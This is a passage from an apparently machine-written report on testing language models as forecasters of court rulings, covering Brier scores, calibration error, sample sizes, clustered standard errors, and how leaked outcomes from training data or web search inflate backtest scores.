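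Resolution doesn't measure whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, yet gets the highest possible resolution. The reliability term penalizes this error, so a tester should never report resolution alone. Small groups also inflate resolution. If someone sorted 57 cases into ten groups at random, the groups' reversal rates would differ by luck, and resolution would average about 0.03, which is higher than the invented model achieved with real information.

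The split can also explain why a score changed. Li and colleagues applied it to a Claude Opus model's forecasts on market questions. The Brier score was better on later questions than on earlier ones (0.193 against 0.207), even though resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034. Lower uncertainty in the later questions and better calibration on them together outweighed the drop in resolution.

### A perfectly calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

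The Court reversed in 73% of cases in its 2024–25 term. If a forecaster had given every case a 73% chance of reversal, all the forecasts would fall into one group, and the forecast would match that group's reversal rate exactly. Reliability and resolution would both be 0, so this perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.197.

Judging forecasters by calibration alone can rank a more useful forecaster below a less useful one. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 does. A second forecaster gives five favorites 10% each and the rest 0.5% each, and one of the favorites wins. The second forecaster looks miscalibrated because 20% of the favorites won, not 10%. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster first, with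 0.0085 against 0.0099.

A skill score compares a model with such a baseline directly:

$$\text{Skill} = 1-\frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse. The invented model's skill is 1 − 0.184/0.197, or about 0.07. If the baseline is the frequency in the test, skill also equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) shows for weather forecasts. A model therefore beats this baseline only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

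Nobody knew the 73% figure before the term ended, though, so the older rate of 65%, which was available when the model made its forecasts, is the fairer comparison. The invented model's skill rises to about 0.10 against a constant forecast of 65%. The tester should state in the plan which rate they will use.

Skill also depends on how the tester pools the cases. Suppose half of a test consists of Supreme Court cases, of which 73% are reversed, and half of ordinary federal appeals, of which 7.9% are reversed. A forecaster who gives each case its own court's rate gets a Brier score of 0.135. The overall reversal rate is about 40%, and a constant forecast at that rate scores 0.241. The forecaster's skill is therefore 0.44, which is high for someone who knows only which court has the case. Calculating skill within each court, with that court's rate as the baseline, gives this forecaster a skill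 of zero.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against the forecast probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. In the invented example, the point for the 95% forecasts is below the diagonal and the one for the 30% forecasts is above it, as is usual for an overconfident model.

When forecasts take many different values, most testers divide the scale into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point per bin. The result can depend heavily on the choice of bins, even with more forecasts than a Supreme Court term provides. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams look very different.

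Their remedy is to set the bins from the data. The method sorts the cases by forecast and puts each in its own bin, with a frequency of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Whenever a bin has a lower frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two and recalculates the frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. Suppose five cases have forecasts of 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so they merge into a bin with a frequency of 50%. The others stay as they are. Because the tester doesn't choose the bins, two people with the same data get the same diagram.

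The curve still needs an indication of how much of its deviation from the diagonal is due to chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, simulate outcomes from them many times, and draw a band around the diagonal that contains most of the simulated curves. A similar check can be done by hand for a single group of forecasts. If the 95% forecasts in the invented example were correct, 34 or fewer reversals in 40 cases would occur only about 1.4% of the time. If the 30% forecasts were correct, nine or more in 20 would occur about 11% of the time. The evidence of overconfidence is therefore much stronger for the 95% forecasts than for the 30% forecasts.

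### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k w_k\,|p_k-q_k|$$

The invented model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.07. The constant 73% forecast gets a perfect 0 even though it gives every case the same probability, so ECE can't be the main score in any test.

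Its other weakness is that luck only ever pushes it up when the forecasts are well calibrated, because a distance can't be negative. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the size of the effect for a squared version of the measure. With *K* bins and *n* cases, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100% should expect a squared error of about *K*/6*n*. The corresponding approximate values for ordinary ECE are:

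| Cases | 3 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to be off by 13 points on a single Supreme Court term. Stiglitz used only three bins for cases for this reason. His model's figure of 0.09 is close to what perfect calibration would produce, but it is also compatible with noticeable miscalibration.

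Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE) most for well-calibrated models. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that, with 200 cases, a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the forecasts were distributed. For a badly calibrated model, the average ECE changes less, but estimates still vary from sample to sample. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a model's average ECE rose only from 0.240 with 500 examples to 0.263 with 50, while the standard deviation between samples rose from 0.008 to 0.038.

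Language models favor round numbers, which can make ECE sensitive to the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2's confidence on a general knowledge test, where most values were 90, 95 or 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the model's ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because a small shift in a boundary moved many answers into another bin. If a model uses only a few values, the tester can treat each value as a bin. Otherwise, bins with equal numbers of cases are better than bins of equal width because they have less bias, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025).

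### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model correctly predicts 47 of 57 cases, or 82%. The standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{57}}\approx 0.051$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 92%. A model with a true accuracy of either 75% or 90% could easily have produced this result.

Even this interval is slightly too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that, with 100 questions, such "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula fails completely when a model gets everything right, giving an interval of zero width for 20 correct answers out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard software provides. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of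 20 and from 71% to 90% for 47 out of 57.

Calibration takes far more data than accuracy, because each part of the probability scale needs its own cases. Suppose a model says 70% when the true frequency is 80%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the error (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no error. The number of questions needed is:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.80-0.70}\right)^2\approx 150$$

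| True frequency when the model says 70% | Questions needed in that bin |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 640 |
| 80% | About 150 |
| 90% | About 33 |

If a fifth of the model's forecasts are near 70%, the tester needs about 750 cases to get 150 in that bin. At 57 cases a term, the Supreme Court would take about 13 years to decide that many. A tester can detect large calibration errors with far fewer cases. A tester can also look for one pattern across the whole scale, such as forecasts that are too extreme everywhere. This test needs fewer cases than checking each bin because it uses all of them at once, but it would miss a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

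### Cases that share a cause

All these sample sizes are valid only if the outcomes are independent, and court rulings often aren't. The nine justices vote on the same case after reading the same briefs. If the model's scores on votes in the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the nine votes carry as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent ones. About 500 votes from a term would then carry as much information as about 100 independent votes.

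Forecasts outside the courts can also depend on one another. The 1,367 events in the Prophet Arena test contained 72,136 contracts, according to Yang and colleagues, and contracts on the same championship or election plainly aren't independent.

When parallel lawsuits depend on the same legal question, a single ruling can greatly change the overall score. Suppose a test has 60 cases, including 20 petitions by immigration detainees that depend on one legal question. The model gives each petition an 80% chance of success. A higher court then rules against the detainees, all 20 petitions fail, and each scores 0.64. The other 40 cases average 0.18, so the overall score is 0.33. If the court had ruled for the detainees, the overall score would have been 0.13.

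The ordinary standard error doesn't reflect this. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the remedy is to treat related questions as a cluster. In a simplified form, with *s* for each case's score and *s̄* for the average:

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{\text{cases in cluster}}(s-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The clustered standard error adds the errors within each cluster before squaring, so they can't cancel out as independent errors would. If the scores of the other 40 cases have a standard deviation of 0.25, the ordinary standard error is 0.04 and the clustered one is 0.11. Miller found a similar ratio, slightly over three, on a real test with many questions about each reading passage.

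Resampling gives an interval without a formula. The tester lists the clusters, counting an unrelated case as a cluster of one, and draws from the list at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many clusters as the original, keeping every case in each cluster drawn. The tester then calculates the score, repeats the draw and calculation 10,000 times, and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way because rewordings of the same question aren't independent. It also cites a finding that typical model evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

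The method needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the clustered formula and ordinary resampling gave overly narrow intervals in small samples, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters did better. With only a dozen groups of related lawsuits, a resampled interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

A whole term can be one cluster. Stiglitz lists some causes that cases in a term share, including the executive branch's posture toward the Court, the public mood and relations among the justices. Resampling from a single term cannot show how much these vary from year to year, so the tester needs forecasts from several terms.

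Shared causes can also put an overconfident model at the top of a ranking. Suppose 20 cases all depend on one question with even odds. A model that forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on them. A model that forecasts 99% scores almost 0 if it is right and 0.98 if it is wrong, so its expected score is about 0.49, which is much worse. But if ten models give extreme forecasts in different directions, some of them will be right and will outrank the model that gave 50%. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top performer in a large comparison may rank first because of this kind of overconfidence. A second test that doesn't depend on the same question would usually expose it.

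### Comparing two models on the same cases

A good way to compare two models is to subtract one model's score from the other's on each case and calculate the average and standard error of the differences, rather than just comparing their averages. Hard cases tend to be hard for every model, so the subtraction largely cancels out the difficulty that both models share.

On 57 cases, two models might each have a standard error of about 0.035. If the tester treats the scores as unrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.050, and only a gap of about 0.10 would stand out from chance at the 5% level. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between the squared errors of different Claude models on later questions. With that correlation, the standard error of the paired difference is:

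$$\sqrt{0.035^2+0.035^2-2\times0.75\times0.035^2}\approx 0.025$$

A gap of 0.05 is now enough. The comparison can include only cases that both models answered. When some cases are related, the tester should resample clusters of differences. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and clustering.

Running each model several times can also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that averaging each model's results on each question before comparing models can reveal differences several times smaller than single runs can. To compare single answers, the tester should average the runs' scores rather than their forecasts.

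The same method can compare a model with a baseline. The invented model beat the constant 73% forecast by 0.013 on 100 cases, but the 95% interval for that difference extends about 0.043 either way, so the test can't show whether the model forecasts better than the baseline. To have an 80% chance of confirming an advantage of that size, the tester would need about 2,150 cases, or more than 30 Supreme Court terms. An advantage twice as large would require a quarter as many cases if the spread of the per-case differences stayed the same.

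### Correcting a model's probabilities

If a model is consistently overconfident, the tester can correct its forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier cases. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A value of *b* below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, and *a* moves them all up or down. For the invented model, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5 would change 95% to 85%, 75% to 70% and 30% to 47%. If the next 100 cases followed the same pattern as the first, the correction would improve the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.177. Fitting the formula and reporting the improvement on the same cases would be misleading, because the formula would also fit chance outcomes in those cases.

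Recalibration keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as *b* is positive. A model that ranks cases badly will therefore still rank them badly, though its forecasts will be less confident.

The method fails when the earlier cases differ from the new ones. If the Court's reversal rate moves from 65% to 73%, a correction fitted to the old rate will tend to give forecasts that are too low. A new version of the model may also be miscalibrated in a different way, so the tester has to fit the formula again. There are often few cases to fit it on, so the values of *a* and *b* from one term may mostly reflect chance. Stiglitz tried Platt scaling on his Supreme Court model but reported the uncorrected probabilities.

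If a language model learned the earlier rulings in training, nearly all its confident forecasts on those cases will be right, and the formula fitted to those forecasts will make its forecasts on undecided cases more extreme when they should be more cautious. The safest data for fitting are sealed forecasts that the same model made before the earlier rulings.

A single correction formula can also leave errors in place when they cancel out across groups. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of reversal to both criminal and civil cases, but the Court reverses in 50% of the criminal ones and 90% of the civil ones. If the two groups are equally large, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated overall, so the formula doesn't change them. Separate formulas would fix this, but each would be fitted to only half the cases. With one term of data, it is usually better to leave the probabilities uncorrected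 and report each group's calibration with its margin of error.

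## Keeping the ruling out of the model's information

A good score means little if the model already knew how some of the cases ended. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.20, but it remembers the ruling in one case out of five and forecasts those cases perfectly. Its measured score is:

$$0.8\times0.20+0.2\times0=0.16$$

A constant forecast of a 73% chance of reversal for every Supreme Court case in the 2024–25 term would have had a Brier score of 0.197. The model is slightly worse than that, but memorized rulings make it look clearly better.

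Even a vague memory of the ruling can make a model's forecast much more accurate. Suppose the court reversed, and the model would have given reversal a 60% chance with no memory of the outcome. If a faint memory of the news coverage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026) give the general rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*: moving a forecast a share *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of its squared error.

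Memory also helps most on surprising cases, which tend to get the most coverage. If the model would score 0.40 without memory on the fifth of the cases it remembers, and 0.15 on the rest, its true score is still 0.20. Its measured score is 0.12, because it scores 0 on the cases it remembers.

Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on news-style documents about forecasting questions, with the outcomes stated for one copy and left out for the other. A single document with the answer improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. A major Supreme Court ruling generates far more than 64 articles, while a trial judge's order on a routine motion may generate none.

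### What counts as contamination

The model should see only information that a forecaster could have had on the forecast date. For an appeal, that includes the lower court's ruling. Anyone forecasting *Chatrie* in May 2026, for example, could and should have read the Fourth Circuit's decision. The model should not see the Supreme Court's decision in the case or anything written with knowledge of it.

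Some copies of a document written before the ruling can still reveal it, because legal databases often attach a case's later history to the opinion. For example, a copy of the Fourth Circuit's decision downloaded in July 2026 may carry a note that the Supreme Court vacated the judgment.

A ruling in one case can also reveal the outcome of another. The day after *Chatrie*, the justices vacated two other geofence rulings. Someone forecasting those two cases on the evening of 29 June could legitimately have used the *Chatrie* opinion as very strong evidence, but the same opinion would contaminate a backtest with a forecast date of 1 June.

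### Training data and the stated cutoff

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, but Paleka and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees that a model has no later information. The date may cover only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then fine-tune the model on newer examples and people's ratings of its answers, which can add later facts, as can the hidden instructions in a chat product. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

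A model can also have information that its first answer leaves out. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's training cutoff, and the model at first answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between President Biden and President Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this could have been a guess, because October newspapers had discussed a possible November meeting.

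Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in answer quality. Grok 4 gave its own cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than both the date its developer gives and the first measured drop. Claude Sonnet 4 had one drop in February 2023 and another in December 2024, shortly before its stated cutoff of January 2025. The researchers suggest the two drops may reflect different stages of training. GPT-OSS-120B's answers got much worse after September 2023, although the paper lists its official cutoff as July 2024.

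These measurements show when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, which helps someone who wants current answers. But a tester needs the last date on which any text about a ruling could have reached the model, and an average over hundreds of questions can't show that date. Refusals make it harder to estimate, because a model that declines to discuss recent events may have been trained on text about them.

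A model's release date is a safer dividing line than its stated training cutoff. If the developer doesn't change the model after release, its training can't include later rulings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 for both the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" and its "training data cutoff", and 9 June 2026 for its release. The Supreme Court decided the tariff case on 20 February, between those dates, so a cautious tester would leave it out. *Chatrie* came out on 29 June, after the release, so it is safe to use if the model can't search the web. Paleka and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff.

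### Search results and edited pages

Many backtests let the model search the web but ask the search engine for pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this date filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for information from after the forecast date. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

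They then gave different sets of pages to a model forecasting 93 questions from 2025, all of which had at least one page that revealed the answer:

| Pages supplied | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leaks | 0.108 |

The effect on a typical backtest is probably smaller, because a real search would return a few leaking pages among dozens of clean ones, and many questions had no page that revealed the answer. But the clean pages hardly improved the forecasts, so a large gain from search in a backtest may come from leaks.

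El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information got past the date filters, and all of them could affect court cases:

- Someone updates an old page. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023. Case trackers and encyclopedia entries change in the same way when a court rules.
- An old article carries new links. A 2016 article had a "related" box with a headline about a 2023 missile launch.
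- The page's own date is wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A page leaves something out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one. A later list of statutes that the Supreme Court has struck down could similarly show that a particular statute survived.

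Leaks were more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025.

Search results can hint at later events even after contaminated pages are blocked, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked high. A search for geofence cases restricted to 2023 might likewise put *Chatrie* first because it later became famous. Dropping an edited page also removes its earlier text, which might have misled the forecaster, so the filtered results can be more helpful than those available at the time.

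The best way to keep pages edited after the ruling from revealing it is to have the model search a copy of the web saved before the ruling. For most court tests, it is simpler and safer to turn search off and give the model a fixed set of case documents from before the ruling.

### A search test on Supreme Court cases

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, ran a backtest on 100 recent Supreme Court cases, with forecast dates between argument and decision. They split the model's written reasons into individual claims and searched for the earliest date each claim could have been public. They then weighted each claim by how much it affected the forecast.

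When the prompt simply told the model to use only information from before the forecast date, 11.7% of the weighted reasoning came from after that date, and the Brier score was 0.185. Adding date-filtered search raised that share to 32.5% but improved the score only to 0.165. A system that checked every claim and discarded those from after the forecast date cut the share to 5.9% and scored 0.182.

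The researchers conclude that leaked information adds little in legal cases because precedents and briefs already support a good forecast. In their test on stocks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, however, performance fell sharply when they suppressed the leaks. The legal result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and 100 cases. If the leaks had included the ruling in a third of those cases, the model's score should have been about 0.12, so most of the leaked claims probably weren't about the ruling. The method also checks only the reasons the model writes down, so it could miss a model that had memorized the petitioner's win but justified its forecast entirely from the briefs.

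The same paper shows that search leaks later information even when the model didn't learn it in training. On 827 questions from other fields that resolved after every model's cutoff, less than 1% of the weighted reasoning came from later information when the models had no search. With date-filtered search, the share was 17% to 19%.

### Case summaries written after the ruling

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording of decisions reveals about the outcome in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. A classifier labelled each claim "win", "loss" or "other" based on a short description and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the final judgments and was instructed to leave out the result.

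Legal experts reviewed the 1,128 test claims, and in 25.6% of them at least one expert still found wording that revealed the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception processed only single words, so it couldn't use a phrase such as "claimant failed to".

The researchers then picked 200 suspect phrases from the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their best classifiers used, and tested the effect of removing them. As before, a perfect classifier has an F-score of 1.

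| What the classifier could use | F-score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases in training, but no suspect ones in the test | 0.609 |
| No suspect phrases in training | 0.616 |

With only the suspect phrases, the classifier still beat two legal experts, who had the same summaries and scored about 0.51. A program tested on text written after the decision can therefore outscore human lawyers by spotting giveaways that they overlook or disregard.

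The list of suspect phrases is rough, though. A language model chose them, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with the model on only 53%. One of the phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for an unpaid wages claim and would appear in the worker's first filing. Some of the 0.561 may therefore come from legitimate information.

Watson and colleagues take the small loss in the last row as evidence that judgments remain usable after an audit. That may be too hopeful, because judges also choose which facts to mention and how to arrange them, and deleting phrases does not undo those choices.

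The human-rights comparison by Medvedeva and colleagues measures the whole effect of hindsight, because it replaced the judgments with documents written before them. For cases decided in 2019, this lowered F-scores by 0.14 to 0.30, compared with less than 0.01 from removing the suspect phrases in the UK study. The courts differ, and the early documents were one-sided, but the contrast suggests that much of the hindsight is in the selection of facts.

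Two other results from the same study support this. The judgments' facts sections were slightly longer than the early documents, but cutting them to a similar length hardly changed the simplest classifier's scores. In 2019, the advanced classifiers beat the simplest one by 0.11 or more on the judgments but did no better than it on the early documents. Stronger models may therefore gain more from hindsight in the text, so a backtest on judgments could exaggerate progress between model generations.

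A tester needs to verify the date of any summary from a case database, even a neutral-looking "facts of the case", before adding it to the frozen documents.

### Questions that hint at their own answers

Choosing questions after the outcomes are known can reveal the answers even if none of the documents leak them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who sees this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is "no", because the question could not have resolved "yes" by then. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of one published set of forecasting questions and at least 10% of another.

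A tester can easily give away the answer accidentally by collecting only lawsuits that have ended. If the question for each is "Will this case end by December 2027?", the answer is always "yes". The fix is to include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date. For lawsuits, this means starting from a list of all the cases open on some past date and asking what had happened in each by a deadline that has already passed.

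Writing questions from news reports causes a different bias, since reporters mostly cover things that happened. One data set included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple classifiers used such shortcuts to answer more than 80% of its yes/no questions correctly. A court question such as "Will the judge sanction the plaintiff's lawyers for citing six invented cases?" has the same problem.

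Resolution criteria can also reveal the result. If only one question in a backtest has a long rule on pardons, the model can infer that a pardon was probably granted. Using standard wording for every case avoids this.

### The cancer-trial audit

Many researchers try to rule out the possibility that a model remembers the outcomes by splitting the test cases by date. If the model does as well on the newest cases as on the old ones, they conclude that it isn't relying on recall. Fezzi's November 2026 audit of forecasts about whether cancer trials would be completed shows how such a split can fail.

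The audit first sorted 675 trials by when their results appeared in the public registry. Claude Opus 5.5's score for ranking the trials fell only slightly from the oldest group to the newest (0.915 to 0.886, where 0.5 is chance). The score of a statistical model with no memory of the trials fell from 0.789 to 0.550. The newer trials therefore appeared to be harder, but Claude still seemed to rank them well.

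But Claude could have seen most of the newest group's outcomes in training. Results often appear about a year after a trial ends, and only 4 of the 137 trials in that group first showed a final status after Claude's training cutoff. The statistical model declined because it relied on updated enrolment figures. Stopped trials had far fewer patients than completed ones in the oldest group but not in the newest.

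The models also recognized the trials. Given a trial's design without its title or registry number, they produced the exact eight-digit number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Given only the number and title, they ranked the trials about as well as from the full design.

Fezzi then used 136 different trials whose status became final after 1 December 2025, the cutoff for GPT-5.5. None of these scores use the enrolment figure:

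| Model | Main set of 675 trials | 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

The drop could mean that the models could no longer rely on memory, or that the later trials were harder. Claude also beat GPT-5.5, and its cutoff is about six months later. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should be largest on trials that ended between the two cutoffs, but it was only 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on trials that ended after both. This is evidence against memory as the reason for the lead, although the 0.24 figure comes from 43 trials, only nine of which stopped early. Either model may still have scored high on the older trials partly by recalling their outcomes.

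Testers should split court cases by the date the outcome became public. A database may not add the opinion until months later, and a judge may announce a ruling in court before the written order appears. Testers should also look for data that reveals how a case ended. The total number of docket entries probably does, because a case that settles early leaves a short docket. Entries are dated, so testers can remove those made after the forecast date, but the docket's heading may still show when the case closed.

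Models probably recognize Supreme Court cases at least as often as they recognize cancer trials, and ordinary lawsuits much less often. Nobody seems to have measured this for either type of court case.

### Checks and what they miss

The most common check is to compare accuracy before and after the cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that it can mislead in both directions. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four models still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061 on a Brier scale. Training data legitimately helps more with questions close to the cutoff because it goes out of date.

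Equal scores don't prove that a test is clean either. Suppose a model scores 0.20 both before and after its cutoff. It may have no memory of the earlier rulings, or the earlier cases may have been harder and memory improved its score on them from 0.24 to 0.20. Testing more cases of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

A better version looks for a sudden jump at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly. Another compares the model with a similar one that couldn't have seen any of the answers. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, though only 60 questions came from before that date. They found no significant leak at the dates they tested for five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison. But even with hundreds of questions, the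 methods could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. They are hard to use on the Supreme Court, which issues few rulings in the weeks around most cutoffs.

Asking the model directly for the outcome takes little effort, and the tester should do it in a separate conversation after saving the forecast. Asking only "Do you know this case?" is useless, because the models in Fezzi's audit claimed to recognize 89% to 99% of the trials. The outcomes they said they remembered were right 72% to 87% of the time, but about 75% of the trials were completed, so guessing could explain part of that accuracy. A model that gives the correct docket number has shown only that it knows the case, since the court assigns the number at the start. Giving the exact date of the ruling or the author of the opinion is better evidence that it knows the outcome. A model that refuses to answer or remembers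 the ruling only vaguely will pass this check even if it has seen the ruling.

Changing the parties' names tests whether a forecast depends on recognizing the case, but it misses models that recognize a case from its facts, as they did with the cancer trials. Names also carry legitimate information, such as whether the federal government is the petitioner, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model had been recalling the result. The tester can instead alter an important fact, for example by changing a late filing to a timely one, and see whether the forecast changes. If it doesn't, the model may be recalling the real result or ignoring the facts. The altered case has no real outcome, so the tester can't score the forecast.

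Removing documents helps show where a forecast comes from. If the model does as well with only the case name as with all the briefs, the briefs aren't the source of its accuracy. The accuracy could still come from memory of the ruling or general knowledge of the Court. The tester can also remove one suspicious document and measure how the forecast changes, but other documents may contain the same hint.

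Auditing retrieved pages catches the most obvious leaks. El Lahib and colleagues used a language model to grade tens of thousands of pages, and it agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134. Such audits can miss bias in search rankings and omissions that hint at the ruling. If the same model audits the pages and makes the forecasts, it may misread a page the same way both times.

Testers still need to check whether a model used outside information, even if they told it not to. The National Law Review included this instruction in its prompt for *Chatrie* but acknowledged that outside information could still have influenced the answers. It published the predictions before the ruling because legal databases and AI tools would soon contain the opinion and commentary on it.

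### Backtests or sealed forecasts only

The main argument for backtests is that they can cover many cases without a long wait. Lera and colleagues had enough test cases to compare areas of law and types of party. A sealed test on that scale would mean waiting years for a huge number of pending cases to be decided.

Backtests are also safer for some systems than for others. The decision trees in that study learned only from earlier cases, and Stiglitz likewise used separate terms for training and testing. Researchers who test a general-purpose chatbot can't control its training data this way. Even in the civil-litigation study, a language model summarized the filings, and if it had learned a lawsuit's outcome in training, some of that information could have entered the summaries.

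Contamination can distort backtests even when they are used only to choose between models or prompts, a common compromise, because it may not affect all the candidates equally. A model with a later cutoff could have been trained on more of the rulings. The prompt with the best backtest score may be the one that elicits the most memorized information, as the changed cutoff date may have done with GPT-4o.

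Sealed forecasts avoid all these problems, but samples are small, results come slowly, and some cases don't end in time. A model can still copy a market price or a law professor's prediction.

A third option gets some of the speed without most of the risk. The tester takes a model released before a set of rulings, turns off search, and supplies only documents from before each decision. In December 2026, someone could run a model released in January on every Supreme Court case decided from February onward and have scores the same day. Models with downloadable weights are best for this because the developer can't change or withdraw them. But the tester still knows the results and could adjust the prompt or the list of cases until the score looked good. The model tested will also always be several months old.

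Claims about how well a current model forecasts court cases should rest mainly on sealed forecasts. Backtests can support these claims if they use cases decided after the model's release. Otherwise, they are best for finding faults in the questions and the software. If a model scores 0.16 in a backtest and 0.20 on similar sealed cases, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the tester should believe the 0.20.

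### When to retire a question

A question stops being a live test when its answer becomes public, which can happen before the docket shows it. If the parties announce a settlement on Monday and file the dismissal on Friday, forecasts from Tuesday onward shouldn't count. Forecasts made after a draft opinion leaks shouldn't count either. The tester should also check the exact time of any forecast made on the day of the ruling.

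After the ruling, whether a question is still usable depends on the model. The *Chatrie* question is still fair for a model released in May 2026 if the developer hasn't changed it since and it can't search, but it is unsafe for one released in September. Related questions may expire at the same time, as those about the other two geofence cases did on 29 June.

A question also loses its value as a test once the tester has used it to choose a prompt, a correction formula or a model, because the score then partly reflects that choice. Publishing questions with their answers may put both into the next models' training data. Testers can still use retired questions to measure recall, by asking each new model for the dates and authors of rulings from the months before and after its stated cutoff.

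## What the tests run so far have found

Almost all published tests of language models on court rulings concern the US Supreme Court, and most report only how many winners or votes a model predicted correctly. Stiglitz's test is the most detailed, and its main scores appear earlier in this report with those of the human crowd and the simple rules.

### A model trained on fourteen terms

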